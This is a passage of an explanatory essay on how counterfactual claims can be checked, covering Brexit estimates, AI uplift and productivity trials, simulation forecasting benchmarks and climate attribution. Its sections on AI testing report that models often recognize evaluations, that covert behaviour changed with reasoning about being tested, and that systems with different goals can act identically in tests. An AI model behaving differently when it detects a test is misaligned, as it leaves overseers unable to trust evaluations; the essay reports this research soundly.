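Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, treat these experiments as actions that a decision maker can choose repeatedly. In their example, a patient's health report goes to a physician and to an AI tool, and both assessments affect the treatment's outcome. A reporting interface could give the physician the patient's current condition and give the tool the condition expected after the patient starts exercising regularly. An ordinary intervention on the report would send the same version to both.

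Whether this is possible depends on how the clinic works. If the report reaches the physician only through the tool's score, the tool would have to score the same patient twice for us to observe the physician's response to one version of the report and the tool's response to the other. The once-only rule forbids that unless someone can rerun the tool from a saved state.

Sending different values of the same variable to different mechanisms can improve results. In one of Park and Lee's simulations, the best ordinary intervention succeeds 82% of the time, while sending two different values succeeds 88% of the time. The gain arises because a hidden factor affects both an intermediate step and the outcome. Success is more likely when the intermediate step responds naturally to that factor than when the step is set directly, but the step responds usefully only if it receives one value of the variable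 while the outcome receives the other.

Counterfactual options do not always help. In another simulation, the best ordinary intervention was as good as any of them. Over 100,000 rounds, an algorithm limited to ordinary interventions had about 1,430 fewer successes than always taking the best action would have produced. The same algorithm with counterfactual options fell about 1,980 short, because it had more actions to try.

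Park and Lee also use data from other populations, but only to choose among ordinary interventions. The decision maker marks on the causal diagram which mechanisms might differ between populations, and can then use data from the other populations to learn about the shared mechanisms. Where this does not determine an action's success rate, it may still put bounds on it. The decision maker can skip any action whose highest possible success rate is below another action's lowest possible rate. In one simulation, this removed two of six actions and cut the shortfall over 10,000 rounds from 38 successes to 13.

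That simulation is a weak test of whether results carry over between populations. The method allowed the populations to differ, but the simulated ones were identical, and the algorithm received exact probabilities instead of estimates from limited data. Park and Lee develop the two extensions separately, so they do not show how to apply the results of a counterfactual experiment in one population to decisions in another.

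## Conditions that cannot be created or observed

The experiments so far require someone to create the condition that a claim describes, for example by giving tablets to patients who would have chosen injections. For many important claims nobody can do that, and what other evidence is available depends on why they can't.

An overseer can reach one of three verdicts about such a claim. If a suitable experiment exists and the only question is whether to pay for it, the claim is costly to check. If the claim can be settled from the data only by adding an assumption that the data cannot confirm, such as that a treatment harms nobody, it is checkable only under assumptions. If two accounts of the world match on everything anyone could observe but differ on the claim, and no outside knowledge favors either, the claim is impossible to check. For example, it is often impossible to check whether one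 particular patient would have recovered without treatment.

### An event that happened once

In June 2016, the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. Nobody can observe how its economy would have grown if it had voted to stay. Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, estimated this from up to 33 other countries. One of their methods, called synthetic control, has three steps:

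1. Find the weighted mix of other countries that best matches the UK's output per person in the ten years before the vote.
2. Keep the weights fixed after the vote.
3. Treat the mix's later growth as the growth the UK would have had, and the UK's shortfall as the effect of Brexit.

The best mix was 61% United States, 11% Estonia, 10% Greece and 7% Italy, with small shares of four other countries. Since such weights can change with the period used, Bloom and colleagues averaged the result with four simpler weightings. The UK did worse than the comparison countries under all five. They used this comparison and data on individual firms to estimate that Brexit had reduced output by 6–8% by 2025.

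The method assumes that the mix would have kept tracking the UK without Brexit. *Factbox-How Brexit is estimated to have hit the UK economy*, a Reuters summary published by the Miami Herald in June 2026, reports objections from the economist Julian Jessop. He points out that American growth has been unusually strong since 2020 and the UK's growth per person has been similar to that of Germany and France. The Covid-19 pandemic also hit countries differently during this period.

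Other researchers got different answers. John Springford, using a method similar to Bloom and colleagues', put the loss at 5.5% by June 2022. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research, using a model of the economy, put it at 2–3% per person by 2023. More years of British data will not settle the disagreement, because none will come from a UK that stayed in the EU, so the size of the loss can be checked only under assumptions.

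This makes it hard to score forecasts of the effect. Around the time of the vote, economists predicted an average long-term loss of about 4%. That forecast was too optimistic if Bloom and colleagues are right about 2025. It looks too pessimistic so far compared with the institute's figure for 2023, although the institute expects the loss to reach 5–6% by 2035.

### Actions too harmful to try

A developer deciding whether to release an AI model may want to know how much it would help someone carry out an attack. Nobody can ethically give the model to real attackers and count the attacks, so researchers instead run human uplift studies, usually randomized trials that compare how well people do a task with and without AI. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners of these studies in July and August 2025. Seven of the 16 studies they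 discussed examined worst-case misuse.

Such studies use students or professionals in place of attackers, whose motives and skills may be very different, and limit participants to a few tasks. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied.

Testing the stages of an action separately avoids some of the danger but requires an assumption about how success at one stage relates to success at the others. Suppose an attack has three stages, and volunteers complete a harmless version of each 50% of the time without AI and 60% with it. If success at each stage is independent, AI raises the chance of completing all three from 12.5% to 21.6%, which is 1.7 times as high. If the same people succeed at every stage, AI raises that chance from 50% to 60%, which is 1.2 times as high. Having each volunteer attempt all three harmless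 versions would show how closely success at the stages is related, but not whether the real stages are as hard as the harmless versions.

Irreversible actions cause a similar problem. A developer who lets the public download a model cannot recall the copies, so a trial release would be as permanent as a full one. Old records cannot help either if nobody has ever taken the action, as with lending to the applicants whom the lender always excluded.

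### Policies that affect everyone

Researchers running randomized trials normally assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. When it does, which is called interference, they can measure the difference between the two groups correctly and still be wrong about the effect of a policy that applies to everyone.

Here are two invented trials, each of which treats half of a town:

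| | Job counseling: share who find work | Vaccination: share infected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treated half | 60% | 5% |
| Untreated half | 40% | 12% |
| Difference in the trial | 20 points more | 7 points fewer |
| If nobody is treated | 50% | 20% |
| If everyone is treated | 50% | 2% |
| Effect of treating everyone | none | 18 points fewer |

In the first trial, the town has jobs for half of its job seekers. Counseling helps people get those jobs ahead of others but creates no new ones. In the second, the vaccine also protects unvaccinated people by slowing the spread of the disease, so the comparison group is better off than it would be without a vaccination program.

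Interference also increases the number of potential outcomes. Without it, each person has only two. If ten people can all affect each other, each has one potential outcome for every combination of treated and untreated people, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

If the effects stay within towns, researchers can randomize whole towns, as the Ghanaian vaccination trial did with villages. They can also randomly assign each town a share of people to treat, such as 10%, 50% or 90%, to see how outcomes change with coverage. This is expensive, but it can work. A policy that affects a whole country at once leaves no untreated towns for comparison.

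Bloom and colleagues faced this problem when they compared British firms with strong EU links to those with weak ones. Firms with no direct links still probably lost business when their customers and suppliers did. This shrinks the measured difference and may help explain why the firm comparison gave a smaller estimate than the country comparison. The country comparison has a similar problem, because Brexit also raised trade barriers for EU countries in the comparison group. To estimate the total effect from either comparison, researchers must make assumptions about how far the damage spread.

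### Outcomes that arrive after the decision

Some outcomes become visible only after the overseer has had to decide. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study distinguished between how well people can use an AI model for a task now and how well they would do in a few years if the developer launched it. A trial before launch measures the first, but safety decisions often depend on the second. Another interviewee said a complete novice might show little uplift at first but succeed after six months of learning to use AI.

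An early outcome can replace a late one only if the overseer knows how they are related. Bloom and colleagues estimate that Brexit had cost 4–6% of output by 2021, so someone who checked the 2016 forecasts after five years would have found them fairly accurate. By 2025 the forecasts looked too small. An analyst who put the loss at 5% in 2021 could have projected 5% for 2025 by assuming that it had stopped growing, or 9% by assuming that it would keep growing at the same rate. The analyst could not have known from the data up to 2021 which assumption was better, and Bloom and colleagues' later estimate falls between the two projections.

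The overseer can eventually answer the question by waiting if people can observe the outcome directly. Until then, the overseer has only a forecast, supported by early outcomes and an assumption about what happens next.

### Developers who do not want to work without AI

A comparison group can also disappear because people change how they live or work. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found this when it tried to repeat a trial of AI coding tools.

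The original trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), studied 16 developers working on software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%. AI actually increased it by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

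A task that took 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, although the developers thought it took about 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted 61 or 62 minutes. Becker and colleagues caution that the slowdown may not apply to other kinds of work or to later AI tools. The trial also shows that people can badly misjudge a counterfactual about their own work, even right after finishing it.

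METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

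One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. A developer might have eight tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9 with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI would then reduce the total from 120 hours to 76, or by 37%. If the developer withholds the two longer tasks, the trial will measure a reduction of only 10%, however many similar developers take part.

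Randomization does not correct this, because the lottery took place after the developers had chosen which tasks to submit. A further bias arose after the lottery, when some developers failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates, but says the data are only very weak evidence of how much larger.

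It is difficult but still possible to create the missing condition, in which developers work without AI. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but this would make it harder to recruit people who refuse to give up AI, and the results would be less precise. These experiments would measure the effect of taking AI away from a developer today, not how productive the same developer would be if AI tools had never existed. Someone used to working with AI may lack some of the habits and skills they would have developed without it, and higher pay would not restore them for an experiment.

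Surveying people takes much less effort than running a trial. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable their work was because of AI. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording, and the median reported increase in speed was threefold. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

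The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR suggests making such questions more realistic by giving respondents some chance of actually losing access for a month. This would give people a reason to answer carefully and create the missing condition, a month without AI, for a few of them.

### A baseline that keeps moving

Even if people are willing to work without AI, researchers must decide what to let them use instead, and the size of the uplift depends on that choice. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies allow only a basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software.

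Suppose people complete a task 20% of the time with a search engine, and each of five successive AI models raises that rate by 5 percentage points. A study that compares each model with the previous one will always find an uplift of 5 points. The fifth model's uplift over the search engine is 25 points. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, because a series of small changes can hide a large one. Both comparisons are valid, but an overseer who wants to know the total risk needs the comparison with the search engine.

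Participants in the control group can also distort the comparison by secretly using AI. If AI raises success from 30% to 50%, and a quarter of the control group uses it, the control group will succeed 35% of the time and the measured uplift will be 15 percentage points instead of 20. Researchers can reduce cheating by blocking websites or supplying restricted laptops. Some offer an amnesty after the study so that participants can admit to using AI.

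The AI model may change during a study. One interviewee noticed a model refusing more requests after an unannounced update, when the earlier version was no longer available. Developers could prevent this by giving researchers a fixed version, but it is harder to keep participants from changing. Another interviewee said that repeating a study with the same people six months later would give a different result because they would be more familiar with AI. A trial's result therefore describes particular people, tools and models at one time, and applying it to later ones requires assuming that they have not changed in ways that would affect the result.

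### Beyond the tested range

Predictions about untested conditions often extend a pattern found in tested ones. Suppose a trial measures recovery at three doses of a drug and finds rates of 40%, 50% and 60%. The table shows two rules that fit these results exactly:

| Dose | Straight line | Curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 mg (tested) | 40% | 40% |
| 10 mg (tested) | 50% | 50% |
| 20 mg (tested) | 60% | 60% |
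| 30 mg | 70% | 60% |
| 40 mg | 80% | 40% |

If d is the dose in milligrams, the straight line is 40 + d and the curve is 40 + d − d(d − 10)(d − 20)/600. They differ by 40 percentage points at 40 mg but by less than one point at every dose from 0 to 20 mg, so even a very large trial within that range could fail to distinguish them.

Assuming a limit on how quickly the recovery rate can change with dose also limits the error. If 60% of patients recover at 20 mg, and each extra milligram changes the rate by at most 2 percentage points, recovery at 21 mg must be between 58% and 62%. At 40 mg it could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. If 40 mg is safe to give, a trial at that dose could check the prediction, though it would be expensive. If 40 mg is unsafe, the prediction depends on knowledge of how the drug works.

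*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) proves a similar result about predicting the actions of one kind of automatic controller. Any model of this kind of controller that fits the actions observed in two states also predicts the action correctly at every point on the straight line through those states. With more observed states, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Away from the line or plane, the prediction error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. This guarantee depends on knowing what kind of controller it is, a much stronger assumption than anyone can usually make about an AI system.

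### What past behavior implies about an AI system

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an AI system's tested behavior reveals about its choices in a new setting. The paper assumes the system acts as if it has an internal model of the world and picks the action with the best expected outcome under that model. It also assumes the system is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of each action in the tested setting.

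One example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In testing, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. Treatment B works for all of these patients, and treatment A works for half. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take another drug, which puts their blood pressure in that range.

It might seem obvious that the system will choose B. But the other 60% of patients may differ in ways that affect how they respond once the drug changes their blood pressure. The tests contain no outcomes for them in that condition, so the system's model could predict anything from total failure to total success:

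- Under treatment B, the predicted success rate is at least 40% and at most 40% + 60% = 100%.
- Under treatment A, it is at least 20% and at most 20% + 60% = 80%.

According to the system's model, B's advantage could therefore be anywhere from −40 points (40 − 80) to 80 points (100 − 20). Testers cannot rule out either choice.

More generally, let p be the share of tested cases in which the new condition already holds, and let s_a be the share of all tested cases in which it holds and action a succeeds. If the system has no other information about a case, its predicted success rate for action a in the new setting is between s_a and s_a + 1 − p. Testers can rule out action a only if, for some other action b,

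s_b > s_a + 1 − p.

In the example, 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6, so testers cannot rule out treatment A. If blood pressures in the range were more common in testing and the success rates within it stayed the same, s_b would be p and s_a would be p/2. Testers could then rule out treatment A once p exceeded two thirds.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. The table gives the resulting limits on B's advantage in the system's model:

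| Assumption | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system is grounded, and testers know what the second drug does | −40 points | 80 points |
| The same, but the system's probabilities may be slightly wrong | −55 | 88 |
| The system pursues a substitute goal, which it meets in at least 90% of the cases where patients do well | −64 | 82 |
| The new setting changes blood pressure in some unknown way | −100 | 100 |

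In the last row, past behavior rules out nothing, but data on the new patients can help again. In one version of the example, knowing how common the blood pressure range is among them raises the lower limit from −100 to −55. If the system does not always choose the better action when the difference is small, testers need a larger guaranteed advantage before they can predict its choice.

Testing the system in more settings can narrow the limits, especially if testers set some of the relevant conditions themselves. Causal knowledge can also narrow them. Bellot and colleagues show that the range shrinks if a recorded characteristic of the patients accounts for all the confounding between blood pressure and the outcome. Behavior can reveal much more when it is observed under enough different conditions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem that an agent's choices reveal a nearly correct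 causal model of its environment if the agent performs nearly optimally across a whole family of interventions. The proof requires unlimited, exact observations of those choices. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent is competent in only some situations, more than one model of the world can explain its behavior.

Behavior alone cannot answer some questions about even a perfectly grounded system. One is whether the system's decisions are fair according to its model, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another social group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the difference in expected outcomes can lie anywhere in a range 100 points wide, whatever the system does in testing.

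### Tests that the system recognizes

If an AI system can tell that it is being tested, a tester who wants to know how it behaves in ordinary use has not created the condition of interest. If the system always recognizes tests, p in the formula above is zero, and the results rule out nothing about ordinary use without a further assumption.

Current systems recognize tests often but not always. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best model would do so 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

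The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behavior, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same anyway. The same paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

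Running more tests of the same kind would not have solved the evaluator's problem. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that systems with different goals can behave identically in every test of a given kind and differently elsewhere.

### When more data of the same kind cannot help

*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) gives a lower bound on the worst-case error rate of deciding anyway. It describes two worlds in which an AI agent proposes a software update. The update is safe in one and harmful in the other, but the records available before deployment are identical. Any rule for approving updates must therefore have the same probabilities of approving (u), rejecting (v) and declining to decide (r) in both worlds. Its error rate is u in the harmful world and v in the safe one. Since u + v = 1 − r, at least one of these rates is (1 − r)/2 or higher. For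 example, a rule that declines to decide 20% of the time is wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two worlds.

Behera and Payal built 272 such pairs of simulated worlds. Each of nine approval rules made the same decisions in both worlds of every pair. They then added a monitor that counts harmful outcomes in each affected group after the update takes effect. With 20,000 observations per world, the monitor reliably identified every safe and every harmful update. New outcomes therefore made the check possible, but it required a lot of data.

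A second set of simulations varied how far the harm rate was from the acceptable limit, how rare the affected group was, and how many outcomes were missing. Only four of the 18 combinations gave reliable answers within 20,000 observations. In a real deployment, the observations needed to identify a harmful update would include people the update had already harmed.

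## Simulated worlds and systems that can be rerun

An overseer who cannot create a condition in the real world may be able to create it in a simulation. A programmer can save a simulation's complete state and run it again as often as anyone likes, whereas a patient can go through the same mechanism only once. The method has four steps:

1. Run the simulated world to a chosen point and save its state.
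2. Give the forecaster a report on that state. Ask for one forecast for the world as it stands and another for the world after a stated change.
3. Load two copies of the saved state, make the change in one copy, and run both.
4. Score each forecast against the branch it describes.

Suppose a simulated town has an outbreak, and a model forecasts 1,000 new infections without a vaccination campaign and 800 with one. The tester runs the simulation both ways from the same starting point and gets 1,200 infections without the campaign and 700 with it. The forecasts were off by 200 and 100, and the campaign prevented 500 infections rather than the predicted 200. Because the tester sees both outcomes for the same town, both cells of the patient table are filled for a single case. If the simulation involves chance, however, the difference between two runs reflects both the campaign and luck, and the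 tester needs many pairs of runs to separate them.

### Counterfactual forecasts about games

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, used simulations to study how well people reason about counterfactuals. Analysts who review an intelligence failure often conclude that another method would have prevented it, and they base advice for future cases on such conclusions. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that hardly anyone had measured which ways of reaching these conclusions are accurate. The FOCUS program was meant to measure this. Because nobody can rerun history, IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations instead.

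One of the simulations was the strategy game Civilization 5. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who took part in the program, explains this choice in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*. Like the real world, the game is complex and partly random, and early events shape later ones, but the organizers can find out what would have happened. Participants had to be careful about applying what they knew about real countries, since the game's logic determines whether the Incas and the Swedes go to war.

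Few results have been published. In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues describe an IARPA-funded competition that fits the program's description. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions about three counterfactual scenarios. Each member made a forecast, discussed it with the others, and revised it. Counting the early forecasts along with the revised ones lowered the teams' error score by 0.0066. Giving more weight to members who had been more accurate about factual outcomes raised the score by 0.0019. These differences are tiny and, at most, hint that accuracy about factual outcomes does not identify the people who are accurate about counterfactual ones.

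IARPA reports that FOCUS helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but it gives no figures. Tetlock called it a "leap of faith" to expect that people who reason well about simulated worlds will also do better in the real one.

A simulation's answers also need checking. *DARPA Ground Truth* describes a US defense research program that tested social scientists' methods on simulations with known causes. The program's evaluators compared each simulation's code with the causal diagram that was supposed to describe it.

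### Freeciv games stopped at turn 60

In *ForecastBench-Sim* (June 2026), Lee, Merrill and Karger applied the same idea to AI forecasters, using Freeciv, a free game modeled on the Civilization series. They stopped 11 games at turn 60 and wrote a report on each, listing every civilization's cities, technologies, treasury and history. Thirty models then answered 4,655 yes-or-no questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilization would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Another 2,310 questions required numerical answers.

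The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The average for all nine worsened from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.264 at turn 270, so on the most distant questions they did worse than always answering 50%. All nine scored below 0.032 on questions about turn 60 itself, so they had little trouble reading the reports. Ten people tried 24 of the numerical questions, and their combined forecast did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

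For the interventional questions, the researchers altered a saved game and ran it forward. One alteration switched a civilization's government to a republic, and the other added 500 gold to its treasury. Each model made one forecast before being told about the change and one after, and the researchers scored both against the altered game. Being told about the change improved all nine models' scores, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. This is an easy test, because a model could improve its forecast of the treasury soon after turn 60 just by adding 500.

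The researchers also checked whether the "if" wording alone affected the answers. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score was 0.165, compared with 0.169 without any condition. With the real change of government, the score was 0.360. The model was therefore responding to the content of the condition, but its forecasts became much worse than a constant forecast of 50%. This result is compatible with the gains for the other models, because Opus 4.5 might have scored even worse without being told of the change. The published gains don't show whether it would have, because they cover nine other models.

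Lee and colleagues describe the intervention tests as demonstrations and say the benchmark is no substitute for real-world forecasting. The games are simplified, and the format of the reports can affect the answers. The computer-controlled opponents also follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt.

### An altered run and an observed history

The altered games tested interventional predictions, because the models were given the state of the game at turn 60 but not how the unaltered game went afterwards. A counterfactual question would start from the finished game. An example is whether a civilization that lost a war at turn 100 would have won it with 500 more gold at turn 60.

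Suppose the outcome of the war depends on one random number between 0 and 1. The civilization wins if the number is below 0.5 without the gold, or below 0.6 with it. The correct forecast for the altered game is therefore a 60% chance of winning. But if the civilization lost without the gold, the number was at least 0.5. The gold would have changed that result only if the number was between 0.5 and 0.6, so the probability that this civilization would have won with it is 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

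A tester can check the 20% figure by collecting many lost games and rerunning each one with the gold and its original random number. If the reruns draw new random numbers instead, the civilization will win 60% of them, whatever happened the first time, so scoring a forecast against one of these reruns cannot test a claim about the observed war.

Programs usually generate their random numbers from a starting value called a seed, but reusing the seed may not give each event the same random numbers as before. If the civilization spends the gold on an extra army and that army's first skirmish uses one random number, every later event gets the number that would have gone to the event after it. Battles on the other side of the map can then turn out differently even though the gold did not otherwise affect them. A programmer can avoid this by giving each event its own supply of random numbers, but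 must then decide which events in the two branches count as the same event.

### A thousand replays of one state

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a larger version of the benchmark, followed in November and tested 24 models on Freeciv, Micropolis (a city simulator) and Starsim (an epidemic simulator). The researchers replayed each saved state 1,000 times with different random numbers, which estimates an event's probability with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. If an event happens in a share q of the replays, a forecast f gets a penalty of (f − q)², the part of the expected Brier score that the forecaster controls. One question can then reveal an error of 10 percentage points, which would take a hundred or more ordinary outcomes to detect.

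In the epidemic simulator, models forecast how many of 5,000 people would catch a disease after day 20. They also forecast the number if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population were vaccinated on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccinations. Without vaccination, only 7 of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the figures in the report. Lee and colleagues point out that the scores under vaccination do not measure the predicted effect of vaccination alone, because they also depend on how well a model forecasts the epidemic itself.

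The researchers had to correct their answer key for this test. They had originally pooled separate epidemics in which the number of infections by day 20 was within 15% of the number in the report, but different people could have been infected in those epidemics. For the numerical questions, they later replaced these epidemics with continuations of the exact saved state. Some error may still be unavoidable, because the models were given only a report, which contains much less information than the saved state.

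In Freeciv, the models also had to update their forecasts after learning a true fact about turns 61 to 90, for example, that a civilization had lost three cities. When the fact mattered, they moved their forecasts in the right direction about nine times out of ten. But they misjudged how far to move them, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

### Rerunning an AI model

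AI models are also software, so an overseer can rerun the model making the forecasts as well as the simulated world it forecasts. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and separate code called the sampler uses a random number to pick a token. Someone who has the model, its input text, the sampler and the random numbers can usually reproduce an answer exactly, then change one word of the input and run the model again with the same random numbers.

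Small details can prevent an exact rerun. Micropolis took a new random seed from the computer's clock whenever it loaded a city, until Lee and colleagues fixed the code. People who use a model over the internet may not have access to the random numbers it uses, and different machines can round the model's calculations differently.

A second answer can therefore differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Lee and colleagues measured this by repeating 100 of the Freeciv questions in the same conversation and telling the models that there was no new information. The forecasts changed by 2.7 percentage points on average, ranging from less than 0.1 for GPT-5.5 to 8.1 for Kimi K2. Revealing a fact changed them by 18.7 points. Without the repeated questions, a tester could not tell how much of that change would have happened anyway.

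Even with perfect records, what a model would have answered depends on how the sampler uses randomness. Suppose a model approves or refuses loan applications. It approves one application with a probability of 60%. If the applicant's name is changed, the probability is 40%. The model approved the original application, and an auditor asks how likely it is that it would have approved the one with the other name:

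| How the sampler works | Original application | Changed name | Chance of approval with the changed name, given that the original was approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same random number, "approve" always listed first | approves below 0.6 | approves below 0.4 | 67% |
| Same random number, likelier answer listed first | approves below 0.6 | refuses below 0.6 | 0% |
| New random number each time | approves below 0.6 | approves below 0.4 | 40% |

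In the top row, the approval shows that the random number was below 0.6, and two thirds of those numbers are also below 0.4. In the middle row, every number that gets the original application approved gets it refused under the other name. All three samplers approve 60% of original applications and 40% of changed ones, so counting answers cannot distinguish them. Similarly, the two recovery rates from a randomized trial did not determine how each patient would have fared under the other treatment.

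Unlike a doctor, the auditor can read the code to find out which row applies, but the answer depends on a programming detail that doesn't affect how often the model approves anyone. To judge whether names influence the model, the auditor should use the drop from 60% to 40%, which is the same for all three samplers. An applicant who asks whether another name would have changed their own result can get an answer only for a particular sampler.

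Rerunning the model also cannot show how people would have responded to a different output. If the applicant bought a house after the approval, a rerun can produce a refusal, but it cannot show what the applicant would have done after being refused.

### Small errors in chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two histories have little in common. If a difference doubles every day, a measurement error of 0.0001 grows to 0.1 in ten days. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely delays this by only about three days.

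Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025), in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, tested how this affects counterfactual predictions. They simulated the chaotic Lorenz and Rössler systems and a population that grows smoothly to a limit. For each, they estimated the system's state and random disturbances from noisy observations, changed the starting point (by only 0.0001 in the chaotic systems), and ran the equations again with the estimated disturbances.

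The estimates of what had actually happened stayed accurate, but the counterfactual predictions did not. In the Lorenz system, the predictions departed from the reference path after about 500 time steps when the researchers used the equations' true parameter values, after about 300 when they used estimated values, and after about 10 when they drew values from the range that the data allowed. Predictions for the growing population stayed close to the reference path when the parameters were exactly or nearly right.

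The actual history of a chaotic system is easier to estimate than a counterfactual one because each new observation corrects the errors that have built up in the estimate. A counterfactual history has no observations, so the errors in its estimate keep growing. A model's close fit to the records is therefore weak evidence that it can predict how the system would have developed from another starting point.

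The experiment probably overstates the problem somewhat. Aalaila and colleagues left the random disturbances out of the reference path but included them in the predictions. In a chaotic system, that difference alone would eventually make the predictions diverge from the reference path, even if they had estimated every disturbance perfectly. But the difference does not explain why the predictions failed so much sooner with uncertain parameters.

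Chaos limits predictions of frequencies less than predictions of individual events. Nobody can predict the weather in Paris on a particular day ten years from now, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January.

### From the simulator to the world

Scores in a simulation measure how well a forecaster predicts that simulation. To test whether they also reflect skill at forecasting real events, Lee and colleagues compared them with scores on real questions. In the June study, the models' Freeciv scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with their scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for events 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 for events 150 turns ahead.

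The November study combined the scores from all three simulators and compared them with three real-world benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Models in common | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus FutureEval | 18 | 0.90 | 0.71 to 0.96 |
| Prophet Arena (prediction-market questions) | 9 | 0.86 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.37 | −0.22 to 0.81 |

More capable models tend to do better on most tests, which alone could produce these correlations. After the researchers adjusted for general capability, all three intervals included zero. The real-world benchmarks also score mainly ordinary forecasts, so even a perfect correlation with them would not show that a model that predicts simulated vaccination campaigns well also predicts real ones well.

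Some of the skill may also be specific to the simulator, and knowing a game's rules for crime and traffic is not much help in forecasting a real city. Lee and colleagues tested the models on 206 statements about how Micropolis works. Models that knew more about the game made better forecasts on questions with middling probabilities, even after the researchers adjusted for general capability.

Lee and colleagues did find one error in both settings. Outcomes exceeded the forecaster's 75th percentile too often. The forecaster gives the outcome a 75% chance of being at or below this value, so no more than 25% of outcomes should exceed it. In Freeciv, 56% did at 150 turns ahead, and in forecasts of historical measles outbreaks in US states, 82% did at 20 weeks ahead. But the researchers found this pattern after another error they had expected did not appear. They had also selected large outbreaks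 and started the forecasts before the peak, which makes surprisingly high outcomes more likely.

Scientists who study the role of climate change in extreme weather have to simulate a world without human emissions, because nobody can observe one. They define an event, such as a heat wave above a certain temperature, and run a climate model many times with today's greenhouse gases and many times without human emissions. Suppose the heat wave occurs in 50 of 1,000 simulated summers with emissions and 10 of 1,000 without them. Emissions have then made it five times as likely, and the share of the risk due to emissions is 1 − 10/50, or 80%. The same formula gives the lower bound on the probability of necessity, so if the simulations are right, there is at least an 80% chance that a given heat wave of this kind would not have happened without emissions.

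Researchers can check the 5% frequency with emissions against records, but only roughly. The model predicts two or three such heat waves in 50 comparable summers, and anything from none to five would be consistent with that. No records exist for today's world without emissions. Measurements from the 19th century come from a climate with much less human influence, but they are sparse, and natural conditions such as volcanic activity were different.

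A second climate model might also give 5% with emissions but 2.5% without them, which would mean that emissions only doubled the risk. Today's weather would fit both models equally well, so choosing between them requires evidence about how the climate responds to change. Climate models predicted much of the global cooling after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, which tested their response to reduced sunlight but only indirectly tested their response to greenhouse gases. The warming of the past century is a more direct test, but air pollution also rose and reflected some sunlight. A model that overstates both the warming from greenhouse gases and the cooling from pollution can match the same temperature record as a model that gets both right.

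## Checks that need no outcome

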